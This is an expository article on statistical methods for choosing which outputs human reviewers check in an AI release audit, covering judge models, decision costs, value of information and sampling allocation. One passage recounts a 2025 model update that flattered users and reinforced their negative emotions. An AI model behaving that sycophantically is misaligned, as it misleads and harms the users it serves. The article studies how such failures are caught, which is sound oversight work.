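# Choosing which AI outputs humans review when an audit must end in release or block

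## What a release audit decides and what it has to work with

A release audit examines an AI model before the public can use it and ends in a decision to release or block the model. The auditor collects outputs from the model, determines how many violate a safety policy, and compares that number with the maximum the policy allows. Software can grade every output cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Human reviewers are more reliable but too expensive to grade more than a small share of the outputs. The best choice of outputs for them to review depends on the purpose of the review.

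The outputs form a pool, a fixed set from which the auditor picks everything that people review. An output violates if it breaks the written policy. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lists six kinds of forbidden content in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), among them hate speech, harassment and medical advice that runs against the scientific consensus. Write yᵢ = 1 if output i violates and yᵢ = 0 if it does not. The violation rate of a pool of N outputs is then

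θ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N.

This rate depends on the pool as much as on the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI can build a pool that resembles ordinary use by taking users' conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one after a user's message, and having the candidate model write the next reply. OpenAI also keeps sets of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For its model GPT-5.4, 21% of replies to such prompts were unsafe in the harassment category, compared with 63 per 100,000 replies, or about 0.06%, in real use. A rate that is tolerable on one kind of pool may therefore be alarming on another, and a verdict applies to real use only to the extent that the pool resembles it.

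A judge is an automated grader, now usually a language model, that gives every output a score or a probability of violation. A cut-off on the score determines which outputs the judge flags and which it passes. Williams and colleagues used such judges for about 1.3 million conversations, far more than any team of people could read. A reviewer is a person whose label on an output serves as the reference. Reviewers also make mistakes, but for now their labels count as correct.

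The budget is the number of reviews the auditor can have done, and a few hundred is realistic. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in everyday conversations that combine text with other media, checked its judge, Claude Opus 5.5, against human labels on 300 randomly drawn conversations. The judge agreed with the human labels on safety in 269 cases, or 89.7%.

The standard for the decision is a limit, the violation rate above which the auditor should block the model. Releasing a model whose rate is above the limit is a wrong release, and blocking one whose rate is below it is a wrong block. The decision loss measures how bad the verdict is, given the true violation rate. It is zero when the verdict is right, and it can be larger for one mistake than for the other.

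### A documented release decision

Laboratories rarely publish enough to reconstruct a whole audit, but Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) comes fairly close. The new model scored 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor on an automated test of safety across languages, 0.4 points better on the corresponding test for text, and the same on images. Staff read the flagged content and concluded that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". Specialist teams also tried to provoke failures by hand, and the model met the "required launch thresholds" on child safety. Google released it in the Gemini app and several other products.

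The release was a formal decision. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says the Launch Review forum approves the company's model releases, and the earlier card for Gemini 3 Pro says the evaluations are meant to "inform decision-making". The process therefore had the main parts of an audit: an automated judge, human reviewers, a limit (at least for child safety) and a verdict.

The account still omits the details an auditor would most want, such as the number of reviews, the number of false positives and the numerical limit for the multilingual test. It also joins two findings with "or", but they have different consequences. Finding a false positive lowers the estimated violation rate, while a violation that is "not egregious" still counts and matters less only if the limit takes severity into account. Because staff read flagged content, their review could expose false alarms but not violations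 the automated test had missed. The same sentence about manual review appears word for word in the Gemini 3 Pro card and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), where automated text safety had worsened by 1.17 points. This repetition is good evidence of a standing practice but weaker evidence of what reviewers found in any one model.

Wrong verdicts also happen. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had done well in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The model turned out to flatter users and reinforce their negative emotions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said that none of its pre-release evaluations had tracked this behaviour. This was a wrong release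 only in a looser sense, because no measured rate had crossed a stated limit. Releasing the model exposed the mistake, whereas a wrong block would probably have gone unnoticed, because nobody sees how a withheld model would have behaved.

### The running example

An invented audit lets us compare selection rules, the rules for choosing which outputs go to reviewers. The pool has 20,000 outputs and the limit is 1%, or 200 violations. The judge flags 400 outputs and passes the other 19,600.

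| Group | Outputs | Share that violates | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 400 | about 30% | about 120 |
| Passed by the judge | 19,600 | about 0.2% | about 39 |
| Whole pool | 20,000 | about 0.8% | about 159 |

The pool actually contains about 41 fewer violations than the limit allows, so the right verdict is release. The budget is 300 reviews, 1.5% of the pool. A wrong release carries a loss of 10 and a wrong block a loss of 1, in whatever unit suits the organisation.

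The auditor knows the size of the pool, the number of flags, the limit, the budget and the two costs, but not the rates in the last two columns of the table. Experience with earlier models may suggest plausible rates, but evidence about this model's violations has to come from the reviews.

The example's rate of 0.8% is 800 violations per 100,000 outputs. Williams and colleagues measured 110 per 100,000 for sexual content from GPT-5.4 in real use, so the example fits a pool of moderately difficult prompts better than a sample of everyday traffic.

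### Score, rate and verdict

The auditor could use the 300 reviews to improve the risk score, which predicts whether each output is a violation. The reviews could instead go towards accurately estimating the violation rate for the whole pool, or only towards deciding between release and block. Achieving one of these goals often does not achieve the others.

The simplest way to get a violation rate from a judge is to count its flags, a method known as "classify and count". Suppose that on N outputs the judge makes FP false positives (harmless outputs that it flags) and FN false negatives (violations that it passes). The share of outputs that it grades wrongly is (FP + FN)/N. The error in the rate is (FP − FN)/N, because each false positive adds one to the count and each false negative takes one away. Sebastiani (2018) points out in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* that most classifiers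 are optimised to minimise the sum of the two errors, while a good estimate of the rate needs a small difference between them. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example of an imperfect classifier that predicts exactly the right number of positives, 1,000, because its errors cancel.

In the running example, the judge's false positives and false negatives do not cancel out. It makes 280 false positives and about 39 false negatives, or about 319 errors in 20,000 outputs, so it grades 98.4% of outputs correctly. But it flags 400 outputs, which is 2% of the pool and twice the limit. An auditor who relied on that count would block a model that should be released.

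A judge that flagged 159 outputs at random would catch about one real violation, so its flags would be useless as a guide to any particular output. But its count would give a rate of 0.8%, and therefore the right verdict. It would also make about 316 errors, which makes it practically as accurate as the previous judge. That is no reason to prefer the random judge, which reaches the right verdict only because the example sets its number of flags at 159. With 250 flags, it would have reached the wrong one. Neither a right verdict nor a good score guarantees the other.

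Even if the scores are probabilities, their average may not equal the violation rate. A score could rank every violation above every harmless output and still average 1.2% over the pool, and an auditor who took that average as the rate would block. A score of 0.8% for every output would lead the same auditor to release, though it doesn't rank the outputs at all. The average over the pool does equal the violation rate when the scores are calibrated, meaning that 5% of the outputs scored 5% are violations, and likewise for every other score. But a judge calibrated on an earlier model may be badly calibrated on a new one, and checking this requires human labels.

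Published agreement figures are of limited help because they don't show how many disagreements are false alarms and how many are misses. In the *DailySafe* check, the judge and humans disagreed on 31 of 300 conversations, an agreement rate of 89.7%. If all 31 were false alarms, counting flags would overstate the unsafe share of that sample by about 10 percentage points. If they were split 16 to 15 between false alarms and misses, the count would be almost exact. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, but with a limit of 1%, the error in the first case would be about ten times the limit.

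An error in the estimated rate changes the verdict only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the limit. In the running example, where the true rate is 0.8%, an estimate of 0.3% is off by 0.5 points but still leads to the right verdict, while an estimate of 1.05% leads to the wrong one with half the error.

Real forecasts also show that a more accurate estimate can lead to a worse choice between two options. Williams and colleagues forecast how common each kind of misbehaviour would be after release and whether it would become more or less common than under the previous model. For harassment by GPT-5.1, they forecast 38.6 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 70.4. Their estimate was too low by almost half, but they correctly predicted a rise. For sexual content from GPT-5.4, they forecast 92.1 and observed 110.2. The error was much smaller in proportion, but they predicted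 a fall and the rate rose. Predicting a rise or fall is different from deciding whether to release or block a model, but both are choices between two answers.

The purpose of a review also affects which outputs deserve one, even when their risk scores stay the same. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this on a benchmark of 720 answers, half of them wrong by design, with capacity to review 144. One queue ranked answers by risk score alone. The other multiplied that score by estimates of how easy the error was to correct and how serious it was. Both queues were almost all wrong answers, but the risk queue contained about 43 errors that the benchmark's rules could repair, and the other queue about 102. Park and colleagues wanted to repair answers before users saw them, not to judge a model, and they used fixed rules in place of human correction, so the size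 of the gain is weak evidence about a release audit. But a release audit probably also needs more than a risk score to choose which outputs to review.

In the running example, both obvious choices look unsatisfactory. If all 300 reviews go to flagged outputs, the reviewers will find about 90 violations and the auditor will know that group well. But they will read none of the 19,600 unflagged outputs, and if about 0.41% of those violate instead of 0.2%, the pool is over the limit. If the auditor draws the 300 at random from the whole pool, only about six will be flagged outputs, and the reviewers can expect between two and three violations in total. A pool exactly at the limit would produce three on average, a difference that is very hard to detect. The auditor can also split the reviews between flagged and unflagged outputs in any proportion, or choose each output based on the labels so far.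 The auditor must choose which 300 of the 20,000 outputs to review without knowing the true rates, when a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong block.

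## The cost of a wrong verdict and the value of one more review

A review is valuable only to the extent that it can improve the verdict, so its value depends on how large the loss from a wrong verdict is. The running example has four losses, one for each combination of the two possible verdicts and the two possible states of the pool.

| | Rate is 1% or less | Rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 10 |
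| Block | 1 | 0 |

The auditor does not know which column applies. Let p be the probability, given what the auditor knows so far, that the rate is above 1%. Releasing the model leads to a loss of 10 with probability p and no loss otherwise, so its expected loss is 10p. Blocking has an expected loss of 1 − p. Release is the better verdict when 10p < 1 − p, which means p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

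An auditor who is 85% sure that the model is within the limit should therefore block it, because releasing would cost 1.5 on average and blocking 0.85. For any other pair of costs, the threshold is the cost of a wrong block divided by the sum of the two costs, so only their ratio matters. An organisation that cannot put a number on either mistake can instead choose the largest chance of exceeding the limit at which it would still release. If it chooses one in eleven, it is treating a wrong release as ten times as bad as a wrong block.

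### What a set of reviews is worth

If the auditor had to decide now, the expected loss would be that of the better verdict:

H(p) = min(10p, 1 − p).

This quantity is a generalised entropy, a measure of uncertainty that depends on the decision to be made. It is zero when the auditor is certain either way and highest at p = 1/11, where both verdicts have an expected loss of about 0.91. At p = 1/2 the auditor is least sure which side of the limit the rate is on, but H is only 0.5 because blocking is clearly the better choice.

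Labels from reviewers change p to some new value p′. The value of information of a set of reviews is the fall in H that the auditor expects from them:

V = H(p) − E[H(p′)].

Here E is an average over all the labels the reviewers might give, weighted by how likely the auditor thinks they are. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out the calculation. The auditor works out p′, the better verdict and that verdict's expected loss for each possible set of labels, then takes the weighted average of the losses. V cannot be negative, since an auditor can always ignore the labels and keep the old verdict.

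The idea is older than its use in machine learning. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces it back at least to David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how much they reduce expected loss. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, instead measured the information in an experiment with Claude Shannon's entropy, which does not refer to any decision. He meant the measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, joined the two approaches. He defined information as the expected fall in uncertainty, and proposed deriving the measure of uncertainty from the losses when the experimenter can specify them.

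Lindley's measure then becomes one case among many. *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues, 2022) shows that Shannon's entropy is the expected loss of someone who must state a probability distribution, when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. If they must state a single number and the loss is the squared error, the expected loss is the variance. The three aims of a review thus fit one formula with different losses: a logarithmic loss on each output for a risk score, a squared error for an estimate of the violation rate, and the table above for a verdict. The same label can greatly reduce the expected loss for one aim without reducing it for another.

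De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that information has zero value if and only if some action that was best beforehand remains best after every possible result. An auditor who would block the release now, and would still block it whatever the reviewers found, therefore gains nothing from the reviews, even if they reveal a lot about the model.

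### A worked example

Suppose the auditor's belief about the violation rate before any review is a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which is roughly what someone would believe after seeing one violation among 100 outputs. Its mean is 1%, its median is about 0.7%, and it gives a 5% chance that the rate is above 3%. The auditor draws outputs at random from the whole pool, which is large enough to treat the draws as independent. After n reviews with k violations, the belief becomes Beta(1 + k, 99 + n − k).

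Under a Beta(1, b) belief, the probability p that the rate exceeds 1% is 0.99ᵇ. Before any review, b is 99, so p is 0.99⁹⁹, or 0.37. The expected loss is 3.7 for releasing and 0.63 for blocking, so the auditor would block.

The strongest evidence for changing that verdict is a sample with no violations. If n reviews are all clean, p′ is 0.99 to the power 99 + n, which is 0.0914 after 139 reviews and 0.0905 after 140. The threshold is 1/11, or about 0.0909. With 139 reviews or fewer, the auditor will block whatever the reviewers find, so a sample of that size has zero value.

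At 140 reviews the value is positive but tiny. The auditor gives a clean sample a probability of 99/239, or 0.41. After a clean sample, releasing is better than blocking by 1 − 11p′, which is only 0.004. The value is the product of the two, about 0.002. At 300 reviews a clean sample is less likely, with a probability of 99/399, or 0.25, but it is much stronger evidence for releasing. It lowers p′ to 0.018, which makes releasing better than blocking by 0.80, so the value is about 0.20.

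| Random reviews | Most violations that still allow release | Chance of a release verdict | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 or fewer | none allow it | 0 | 0 |
| 140 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.002 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.151 |
| 250 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.190 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.199 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.273 |

The value of reviewing rises unevenly with the number of reviews. Going from 140 to 150 reviews adds about 0.038, but going from 290 to 300 adds less than 0.001. At 301 reviews the auditor could find one violation and still release, and the value starts rising faster again. Raiffa and Schlaifer found the same pattern for a Beta belief and a sample of successes and failures. In their case, the value is zero until the sample is large enough to reverse the initial choice, and then it rises in spurts. Their loss grows in proportion to the distance from a break-even rate, whereas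 the loss here jumps at the limit, so the pattern does not depend on the jump.

Knowing the rate exactly would be worth 0.63, because it would remove the expected loss from blocking. The 300 reviews are worth a little under a third of that. If a wrong block cost the organisation $100,000, the reviews would be worth about $20,000, or $66 each, and no amount of reviewing could be worth more than $63,000.

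In the running example, 300 random reviews have about a 9% chance of finding no violations, so more than nine times in ten, an auditor who follows the rule correctly would block a model that should be released. This is partly deliberate, because the example treats wrongly releasing a model as worse than wrongly blocking one.

### When one review at a time is worth nothing

Many selection rules calculate the value of each possible next review, choose the highest, update the belief with the resulting label, and repeat. In the worked example, such a rule cannot rank the options because every possible next review is worth zero. Reviewing an output that the judge flagged would hardly help, since no single label could plausibly lower p from 0.37 to 0.09.

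H consists of two straight lines that meet at p = 1/11. Before a review, the expected value of p′ is p. If every possible p′ is on the same side of 1/11 as p, the average of H(p′) equals H(p), so the expected fall in H is zero. A review therefore has value only if some result would move p′ past 1/11.

The long stretch of worthless reviews appears when the auditor starts out in favour of blocking and needs many clean outputs to change course, which is not the case in every audit. When violations are rare, each clean output shifts the auditor's belief very little, while a single violation shifts it a long way. If the two wrong verdicts were equally bad, the threshold would be 1/2, and the auditor in the example would start out in favour of release. One violation in the first review would then raise p from 0.37 to 0.74 and reverse the verdict, so that review would be worth about 0.005.

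*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020), a guide for scientists who can run only a few experiments, describes the same problem. When an experiment can only succeed or fail, the value of repeating it almost always follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. The guide compares judging from one such result to judging a baseball player after one at-bat.

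Economists have argued over how general the flat start is. Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that this depends on how one measures the amount, and that the value rises fastest at the start under a natural measure. Both can be right, but an audit's cost depends on the number of reviews, and by that measure the curve in the example is flat up to 139 reviews.

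One remedy is to value reviews in batches. For each kind of review, the auditor finds the batch size with the highest average value per review, then compares the kinds by that average. Frazier and Powell (2010) proposed this in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*. The auditor uses the average only to choose the next review and can then recalculate, so there is no need to commit to the whole batch. In the worked example, the best batch is about 225 random reviews, worth an average of 0.0008 each. The auditor can compare that figure with the one for another kind of review, such as reviewing only outputs that the judge passed.

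Batches also change how an auditor should divide a budget. Frazier and Powell found that, among many identical options, it is often better to ignore some than to measure all equally. Suppose an auditor has 300 reviews for three models and holds the Beta(1, 99) belief about each. Giving each model 100 reviews is worth zero, because no sample of 100 can change a verdict. Giving two models 150 each is worth 0.08, and giving one model all 300 is worth 0.20.

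The other remedy is to look ahead, working out what the auditor would do after each possible sequence of labels until the budget runs out. This is the correct calculation, but it grows very quickly. With 20,000 outputs to choose from and two possible labels for each, even two steps produce about 1.6 billion paths. The calculation shrinks if the auditor treats outputs within a group as interchangeable. With two groups, flagged and passed, only the counts of clean and violating outputs found in each group matter. A budget of 300 reviews then gives about 350 million possible sets of counts, which a computer can work through backwards from the end. However, this method ignores any differences between outputs in the same group.

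### Deriving the selection rule from the loss

Active learning is the field of machine learning that studies which examples to have labelled. Its usual rules use a fixed measure of uncertainty, such as Shannon entropy or variance. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) argue in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* that the loss of the final decision should determine the rule instead. Their objective is the expected posterior uncertainty, which generalises E[H(p′)] above to any loss and any set of actions. The data that minimise it are also the data with the highest value of information.

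The objective is usually hard to compute. For every possible set of labels, one must first find the best action, and the action might be any number or any probability distribution. Huang and colleagues show that this inner search disappears for a large family of losses called weighted Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function φ, one that curves upwards everywhere. The loss of stating a when the truth is x is the gap between φ(x) and the straight line that touches φ at a:

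D(x, a) = φ(x) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(x − a).

Setting φ(x) = x² gives the squared error, (x − a)². Other choices of φ give other losses, including the logarithmic loss. The user may also multiply the loss by a weight w(x), so that mistakes about some values count for more, and may apply the formula to a transformation of the truth.

For all such losses the best action is an average of the truth, with probabilities adjusted by the weights. The theorem then gives the smallest expected loss directly:

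H = w̄ · (E_w[φ(x)] − φ(E_w[x])),

where w̄ is the average weight and E_w is the average under the adjusted probabilities. For the plain squared error this is E[x²] − E[x]², the variance. The computer no longer has to search for the best action, although it still has to average over the labels that might arrive.

The experiments compare rules that match the final loss with rules that do not. In the simplest, a model learned a one-dimensional curve from three labelled points and 25 more selected by the rule being tested. One rule targeted squared error, and the other targeted a weighted version that counted errors much more heavily where the curve was high. Huang and colleagues ran both rules and random selection 25 times each and scored all three under both losses.

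| Selection rule | Ordinary test loss | Weighted test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the ordinary loss | 0.34 | 107 |
| Targets the weighted loss | 1.59 | 72 |
| Random choice | 0.92 | 343 |

Each rule performed best on the loss it was designed for. The matched rule reduced the weighted loss by about a third, while the mismatched rule raised the ordinary loss more than fourfold and did worse than random choice. The ordering was the same on three real data sets, which covered concrete, yachts and house prices. Huang and colleagues also found that the matched rule did better on three classification tasks in which two classes counted 50 times as much as the others.

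These experiments measured accuracy over many predictions, so they support the general principle more than any particular rule for an audit. The methods they tested also chose labels one at a time, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge falls short of full planning. Choosing one at a time worked because variance and Shannon entropy curve smoothly, so even one informative label reduces them, which is not guaranteed for a loss with the shape of H.

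When the weights are equal, a Bregman loss makes the mean of the belief the best action, and under mild conditions only a Bregman loss always does so. This theorem does not cover the choice between release and block, because two beliefs with the same mean can have different best verdicts. Suppose one auditor is certain that the rate is 0.8%, while another gives an 80% chance to a rate of 0.3% and a 20% chance to a rate of 2.8%. The mean is 0.8% for both, but the first should release and the second, with p = 0.2, should block.

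Replacing the rate with a variable that is 1 when the limit is exceeded and 0 otherwise comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because the mean of that variable is p. But the theorem also requires a continuous range of actions and a strictly convex φ, whereas an auditor who must release or block has only two actions and an expected loss H with two straight sides. If the auditor instead had to report p and were penalized by the squared error, the expected loss would be p(1 − p), a smooth curve on which every label that moves p has some value.

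The theorem saves little work when the verdict is either release or block. It avoids a search for the best action, and with two actions that search only compares 10p′ with 1 − p′. The hard part is averaging over the possible labels. For 300 random reviews, this is quick because there are only 301 possible counts of violations. But if each output has its own probability of violating, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of labels, so the auditor has to simulate a sample of them.

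### Labels that help to identify the best decision

*Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues, 2021) is the earlier proposal closest to selecting reviews for a verdict. Its typical case is a doctor who must choose a treatment for a new patient and can pay to learn how some earlier patients fared. The method uses the current model to calculate the probability that each treatment is best for the new patient, then requests the earlier patient's outcome expected to reduce the Shannon entropy of those probabilities the most.

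They tested the method on invented data, on a partly simulated medical data set with three possible decisions, and on records of 606 patients with knee trouble, where the decision was when to schedule the next examination. They repeated each test 200 times, allowing ten new labels each time. Their method chose the right decision more often than all five alternatives on each data set. On the knee records, which had five possible decisions and real outcomes, the alternatives barely improved the decisions. The result is encouraging for audits because ten labels is so few, although a patient's best treatment is a different kind of unknown from the violation rate of a pool.

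For an audit, the method would reduce the entropy of the answer to whether the rate is above the limit. In the worked example, that entropy is 0.95 bits before any review, and the first random review reduces it by 0.004 bits on average, even though its decision value is zero. A rule that chooses one label at a time could therefore compare labels by their expected reduction in entropy when a single review has no decision value.

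But entropy does not depend on the costs. It is highest at p = 1/2, while the verdict changes at 1/11. If reviews move p from 0.5 to 0.2, the entropy falls by 0.28 bits and the auditor still blocks. A move from 0.12 to 0.06 lowers it by only 0.20 bits but changes the verdict from block to release. The method therefore works best when the costs are roughly equal, or early in an audit, when no single review can change the verdict and the auditor needs another measure of progress.

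Calculating the value of one more review can also be slow. Filstroff and colleagues refit their model for every candidate and every simulated label, which they name as the main limitation. With 20,000 outputs and two possible labels for each, an auditor would need 40,000 refits before the first review. This is trivial if the auditor's model only counts violations in a few groups, but not if it represents every output in detail. Filstroff and colleagues' version also selects one label at a time, whereas an auditor may prefer to send reviewers a batch.

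### Disputed costs and doubtful beliefs

People may disagree about the costs because the developer bears most of the cost of a wrong block, while users and the public bear much of the cost of a wrong release. A ratio of 10 to 1 may seem far too high to one side and far too low to the other. Raiffa and Schlaifer argued that leaving the costs unstated does not remove them. They complained that in practice people treat conventional error levels such as 5% "with the same superstitious awe that is usually reserved for the number 13". A fixed level of 5% also implies a ratio of costs, even though nobody has chosen that ratio.

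That is a good reason to state the costs, but it does not settle what they are. It is more practical to report the range of costs over which the verdict holds. Release is right whenever a wrong release costs less than (1 − p)/p times as much as a wrong block. For 300 random reviews and the Beta(1, 99) belief, this gives the following.

| Violations found | Probability that the rate exceeds 1% | Verdict at 10 to 1 | Release is right if a wrong release costs less than |
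|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | Release | 54 wrong blocks |
| 1 | 9.1% | Block | just under 10 wrong blocks |
| 2 | 23.8% | Block | 3.2 wrong blocks |
| 3 | 43.4% | Block | 1.3 wrong blocks |

If the reviewers find no violations, people who put the cost ratio at 2 or at 50 can agree to release. If the reviewers find one, the verdict is block at a ratio of 10 but release at 9, so the auditor should say that the decision depends on the costs. The ratio also affects which reviews are worth having, so an auditor who expects a dispute over it should compare selection rules at several ratios before spending the budget.

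Another possible objection is that the table assigns the same loss, 10, to releasing a model with a 1.01% violation rate as to releasing one at 5%. Raiffa and Schlaifer's proportional loss avoids this and makes the verdict depend only on the mean of the auditor's belief. The Beta(1, 99) belief has a mean of exactly 1%. If that were also the break-even rate, the auditor would start undecided and even the first review would have some value, as De Lara and Gossner's results for undecided decision-makers imply. The right loss depends on whether exceeding the limit is itself the harm, as with a legal or contractual threshold, or whether the harm grows with the number of violations.

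The starting belief is harder to defend than the costs, because it can be wrong. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* advises that a correct first guess matters less than an honest range of uncertainty that is wide enough to include the truth. The auditor can also try several beliefs. Under a Beta(1, 1) belief, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Under a Beta(1, 299) belief, which an auditor might hold after a run of good models, the expected rate is about 0.3%. If 300 reviews find no violations, the probability of exceeding the limit is 4.9% under the first belief and 0.2% under the second, and both lead to release. If they find one violation, the probabilities are 19.6% and 1.7%, so the first belief leads to a block and the second to release.

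The prior belief also determines how much evidence a release requires. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the auditor needs 238 clean reviews to release, compared with 140 from Beta(1, 99). From Beta(1, 299), the auditor would release without any review. The last case is the most worrying because a good record with earlier models may be weak evidence about a new one. An auditor who trusts none of these beliefs can use a method that limits the chance of a wrong verdict without a prior belief.

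## Selection for an accurate rate, and when it also gives the best verdict

An auditor who does not want to state a prior belief can estimate the violation rate from the reviews alone and compare the estimate with the limit. The auditor selects the outputs whose review would make the estimate most accurate, and considers how serious a wrong release or a wrong block would be only at the last step. Under certain conditions, this method gives the best verdict however serious each error is, but real audits usually fail to meet at least one of those conditions.

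The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its error over repeated draws of the sample, and the variance is the square of the standard error. An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average over those draws.

### Weighting each review by its chance of selection

Suppose the auditor in the running example has reviewers check 52 flagged outputs and 248 unflagged ones. On average, they will find about 16 violations among the flagged outputs and half a violation among the unflagged ones. That is 5.4% of the sample, nearly seven times the true rate, because flagged outputs make up a much larger share of the sample than of all outputs.

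Inverse-probability weighting removes the distortion. Let πᵢ be the labelling probability of output i, the probability with which the selection rule sends it to review. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) × (sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the reviewed outputs).

Each flagged output here has a 52/400, or 13%, chance of being reviewed, so each reviewed one represents 7.7 outputs. Each unflagged output has a 248/19,600, or 1.3%, chance, so each reviewed one represents 79. The expected estimate is about 120 violations in the flagged group and 39 in the unflagged group, which matches the true totals.

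The method is unbiased because output i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and adds yᵢ/πᵢ when it does, which makes its average contribution yᵢ. This holds only if every output has some chance of review, however small. The estimate is noisy, because a single violation among the unflagged reviews raises it by 0.4 percentage points.

### What a judge can add

Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's predictions for the whole pool and uses the reviews to correct them. If fᵢ is the prediction for output i and the auditor draws the reviews at random, the estimate is

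θ̂ = (average of fᵢ over the pool) + (average of yᵢ − fᵢ over the reviewed outputs).

The first average carries no sampling error because the judge has graded every output. The estimate's variance is therefore that of yᵢ − fᵢ divided by the number of reviews, and a judge helps if its mistakes vary less than the labels.

In the running example, counting every flag as a full violation gives a standard error of 0.73 points with 300 random reviews, compared with 0.51 when the judge is ignored, because the 280 false alarms add more noise than the 120 correct flags remove. Multiplying the predictions by a factor λ fixes this. The best λ is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f. Here it is about 0.3, so a flag counts as roughly 30% of a violation, and the standard error falls to 0.45. But the auditor has to estimate λ, and 300 random reviews would include only about six flagged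 outputs.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many reviews a judge can save in this setting. When the auditor draws reviews at random and the judge answers only yes or no, no unbiased estimate beats the one with the best λ. The judge then multiplies the effective number of reviews by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its labels and the reviewers'. In the running example ρ² is 0.22 and the factor is 1.28, so 300 reviews with the judge give the same precision as about 385 without it.

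Their main theorem limits ρ² to at most one half, and the factor to at most two, if the judge agrees with the reviewers no more often than the model succeeds at its task. In a safety audit, success means a safe output. The example's model is safe 99.2% of the time and its judge is right 98.4% of the time, so the limit applies. It will apply to most audits of well-behaved models, because a judge for this pool would have to be wrong on fewer than 0.8% of outputs to exceed it. A more general version of the theorem allows a factor of up to 2/ε for a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model. A factor of ten would therefore require a judge that makes at most 32 errors in 20,000 outputs.

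Even a judge with high agreement may save no reviews. Dorner and colleagues show that, for every agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%, a judge can be unbiased yet uncorrelated with the truth. The judge that flagged 159 outputs at random was one of these, and its labels would not save any reviews.

They also computed the best possible factor on two benchmarks, one of exam questions and one of chatbot answers that experts had compared. It stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge gave scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the factor rose somewhat but stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better. The models are old, but the theorem does not depend on them. However, it assumes random sampling, and an auditor can also use the judge to decide which outputs to review.

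### Neyman allocation

Neyman allocation, which takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides the reviews among groups of outputs so as to minimise the variance of the estimated rate. Group h has N_h outputs, and its labels have a standard deviation of σ_h, which is √(r(1 − r)) if a share r of them violate. Out of n reviews, the group receives

n_h = n × N_h σ_h / (sum of N_k σ_k over all groups).

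The standard deviation is 0.458 in the flagged group and 0.045 in the unflagged group. Multiplying each by its group's size gives 183 and 876, so the flagged group gets 17% of the reviews, or 52 of 300. This is more than its 2% share of the pool because its labels are much harder to predict. The unflagged group still gets 248 reviews because it is much larger.

| Plan for 300 reviews | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error (points) |
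|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, judge ignored | about 6 | about 294 | 0.51 |
| Uniform, corrected with the judge | about 6 | about 294 | 0.45 |
| Neyman allocation | 52 | 248 | 0.31 |
| Mostly flagged outputs | 270 | 30 | 0.80 |
| Only flagged outputs | 300 | 0 | no unbiased estimate |

Neyman allocation estimates the rate as accurately as about 845 uniform reviews, 2.8 times the number it uses. This is consistent with the limit of two, which applies only to random sampling.

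The same idea works for individual outputs. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed collecting labels where a model is uncertain and relying on its predictions where it is confident, while keeping valid confidence intervals. The estimate combines the two methods above:

θ̂ = (1/N) × (sum over the pool of fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ)ξᵢ/πᵢ),

where ξᵢ is 1 if output i goes to review and 0 otherwise. An output whose prediction has an expected squared error of eᵢ² adds eᵢ²/πᵢ to the part of the variance that the auditor controls. A little more labelling probability reduces that term at the rate eᵢ²/πᵢ². The best rule makes this rate equal for all outputs, so πᵢ must be proportional to eᵢ. If the judge gives calibrated probabilities, eᵢ is √(fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)), and an output with a 30% risk is about ten times as likely to go to review as one with a 0.2% risk. In the running example, that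 reproduces the split of 52 and 248.

The auditor does not know the errors in advance and must guess them. If an output with a large error is given a tiny probability of being labelled, it adds an enormous term to the variance. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, deliberately produced this failure with survey data on a presidential candidate's approval. They trained the predictive model on so few people that its uncertainty scores were poor, and choosing whom to survey by those scores gave a less accurate estimate than choosing at random.

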